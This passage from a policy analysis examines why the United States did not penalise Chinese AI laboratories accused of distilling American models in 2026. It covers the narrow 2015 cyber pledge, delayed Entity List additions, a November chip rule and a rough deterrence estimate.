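A 2017 case shows how narrow the pledge's wording was. Prosecutors charged three people at a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with hacking several companies, including Trimble, an American maker of satellite navigation equipment. The thefts from Trimble took place in the winter after the pledge and included plans for a commercial product. Outside researchers had linked Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security, but the prosecutors did not allege that the government was involved. Without that link, the thefts were crimes but did not break the pledge, which covered only theft that governments would "conduct or knowingly support".

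In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month prosecutors charged two men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security to break into more than 45 technology companies, as well as government bodies including the US Navy. The Justice Department called this a violation of the agreement, and China denied it. The charges were hacking, fraud and identity theft, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the men meant to help Chinese companies.

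The 2015 line was clearly worded but hard to apply, because it depended on what someone intended to do with a stolen file, and the best evidence of that was usually in China. A plan for a jet engine, for example, can help both an airline's supplier and an air force.

A threat against stealing AI would face the same difficulty if it covered only theft for commercial purposes. If a Chinese intelligence service copied Claude's weights to look for software vulnerabilities, it could claim, probably correctly, that the pledge allowed this. If it then gave the file to DeepSeek, the theft would violate the pledge, but an accuser would have to find out about the handover. A red line for model weights needs to prohibit stealing them for any purpose.

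The pledge fits distillation even less well. American agencies have alleged only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is less than knowingly supporting them. The two sides also disagree about whether a model's answers are a trade secret.

### What Washington did after accusing the laboratories

The United States first took its complaint to other governments. On 24 April 2026, a day after the White House memorandum on distillation, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Just Security considers such direct signalling necessary to any strategy. The text of the message isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it named a penalty. In the memorandum, the White House had promised only to explore penalties.

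In June Reuters reported that an interagency committee had agreed in 2025 to penalize DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies by adding them to the Entity List. Administration officials had not gone ahead because they wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to two people familiar with the matter. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted a professor who welcomed the reported delay as "a positive signal".

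Meanwhile, Beijing was showing that listing Chinese companies could bring retaliation. Earlier that month the Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and two carmakers to its own list of companies with alleged military links. On 22 June China banned exports of goods with possible military uses to ten American companies and said it was responding to the Pentagon. The ten, named in Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026), included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply of minerals that China dominates.

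The accusations escalated in July. On July 21, SiliconANGLE reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies (*US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). The next day, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology", and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a heist (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce promised to take "all necessary measures" in response to any sanctions (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026).

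No sanctions followed the accusations. When the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in September, their three immediate recommendations were all defensive measures for American companies. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou. It appears to have neither issued one nor added any company to the Entity List over distillation by early December.

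### The November chip rule

The closest thing to a penalty was a Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

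The rule hurts the laboratories accused of distillation, but it does not seem to be punishment for distilling. Commerce said the rule was meant to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman praised it for closing export control loopholes and did not mention distillation either. The rule applies to companies because their headquarters are in China, so a laboratory that has never opened a false account faces the same restrictions as MiniMax, and MiniMax can't escape them by closing its accounts.

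The rule could even make distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in a story AsiaOne carried, that the technique appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The American model answers a hard question once, and the Chinese team can reuse the answer in its own training. That saving is worth more when chips are scarcer.

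### Whether the campaigns slowed

The April warnings don't seem to have reduced distillation. Anthropic counted 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges in its February report. In July, nearly three months after the message to Beijing, it counted about 860,000 a day for two weeks. The operation to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models also took place that month. Anthropic may have become better at spotting DeepSeek's accounts, which would exaggerate the increase.

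Distillers first showed signs of trouble in the autumn, after American developers had tightened their defences. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (its weights), in November. It missed that date partly because safeguards against distillation were working better, The Business Times reports, citing a person familiar with the matter. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model a quarter of that size. If the account is right, the safeguards made distillation harder, but the delay doesn't show whether Z.AI feared sanctions, and the company may have been trying to distil as hard as ever.

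A laboratory watching all this could make a rough estimate of its own risk. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating a chance from a short record, gives

q ≈ (s + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of cases so far and s the number that brought a penalty. The agencies named six companies, and none has received a penalty for distillation, so q comes to 1/8. Suppose the government can prove a campaign 90% of the time. A penalty would then have to cost the laboratory almost nine times what it gained before the threat deterred it. This probably overstates the evidence, because one administration made all six decisions during one trade truce. If they count as a single case, q is 1/3, and the penalty would have to cost a little over three times the gain.

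Press's theory offers Washington little reassurance. A laboratory that ignored the past and considered only what the United States has at stake would see how much the administration wants from Beijing, and could reach a similar estimate.

### Why Washington held back

The evidence favours competing aims in dealing with Beijing as the reason for the delayed Entity List additions. Reuters' sources gave that reason, and the delay covered more than 100 companies, including the memory chip maker CXMT. Neither confusion about what counts as distillation nor doubt about how much it helps can explain why officials spared CXMT.

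The truce also depends on restraint from both sides. On 9 November China extended its suspension of trade and investment bans on certain American companies for only two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Sanctioning a famous Chinese laboratory would have put such arrangements at risk.

Yet the administration took other steps that angered Beijing, expanding the Pentagon list in June, imposing an extra 12.5% tariff on Chinese goods in July, and introducing the chip rule during the week of the summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The wish for good relations evidently did not prevent every hostile measure. Officials may have decided that they could risk only so much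 friction, and that restricting chips justified it better than responding to distillation would. If so, competing aims and doubts about the harm from distillation both played a part, because officials would have been weighing the value of each measure.

The public statements show little such doubt. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this. But officials who want other governments to take a complaint seriously have reason to sound certain, and those who decide on sanctions may have been less sure in private.

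The explanation that the line was unclear is the hardest to test. In the July talks in Chengdu, Commerce officials warned only that collecting outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft, which suggests that they had not decided which cases. This uncertainty can't have legally prevented an Entity List addition, because the legal test doesn't require showing that the company stole anything. It could still have made officials reluctant, since they would have had to defend the decision to allies and to American companies that use Chinese models. No published document shows that anyone inside the government raised this objection.

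The DeepSeek decision also may not have been about distillation. The committee approved the listing in 2025, before Anthropic published its figures and the White House issued its memorandum. In June 2025 a senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, which would have been reason enough to list it. OpenAI had complained of distillation by then too, so distillation could have been among the grounds, but public accounts of the decision don't give the grounds. If the listing was based on military ties, the delay shows that Washington was reluctant to punish a leading Chinese laboratory, but not that it had considered punishing one for distillation and decided against it.
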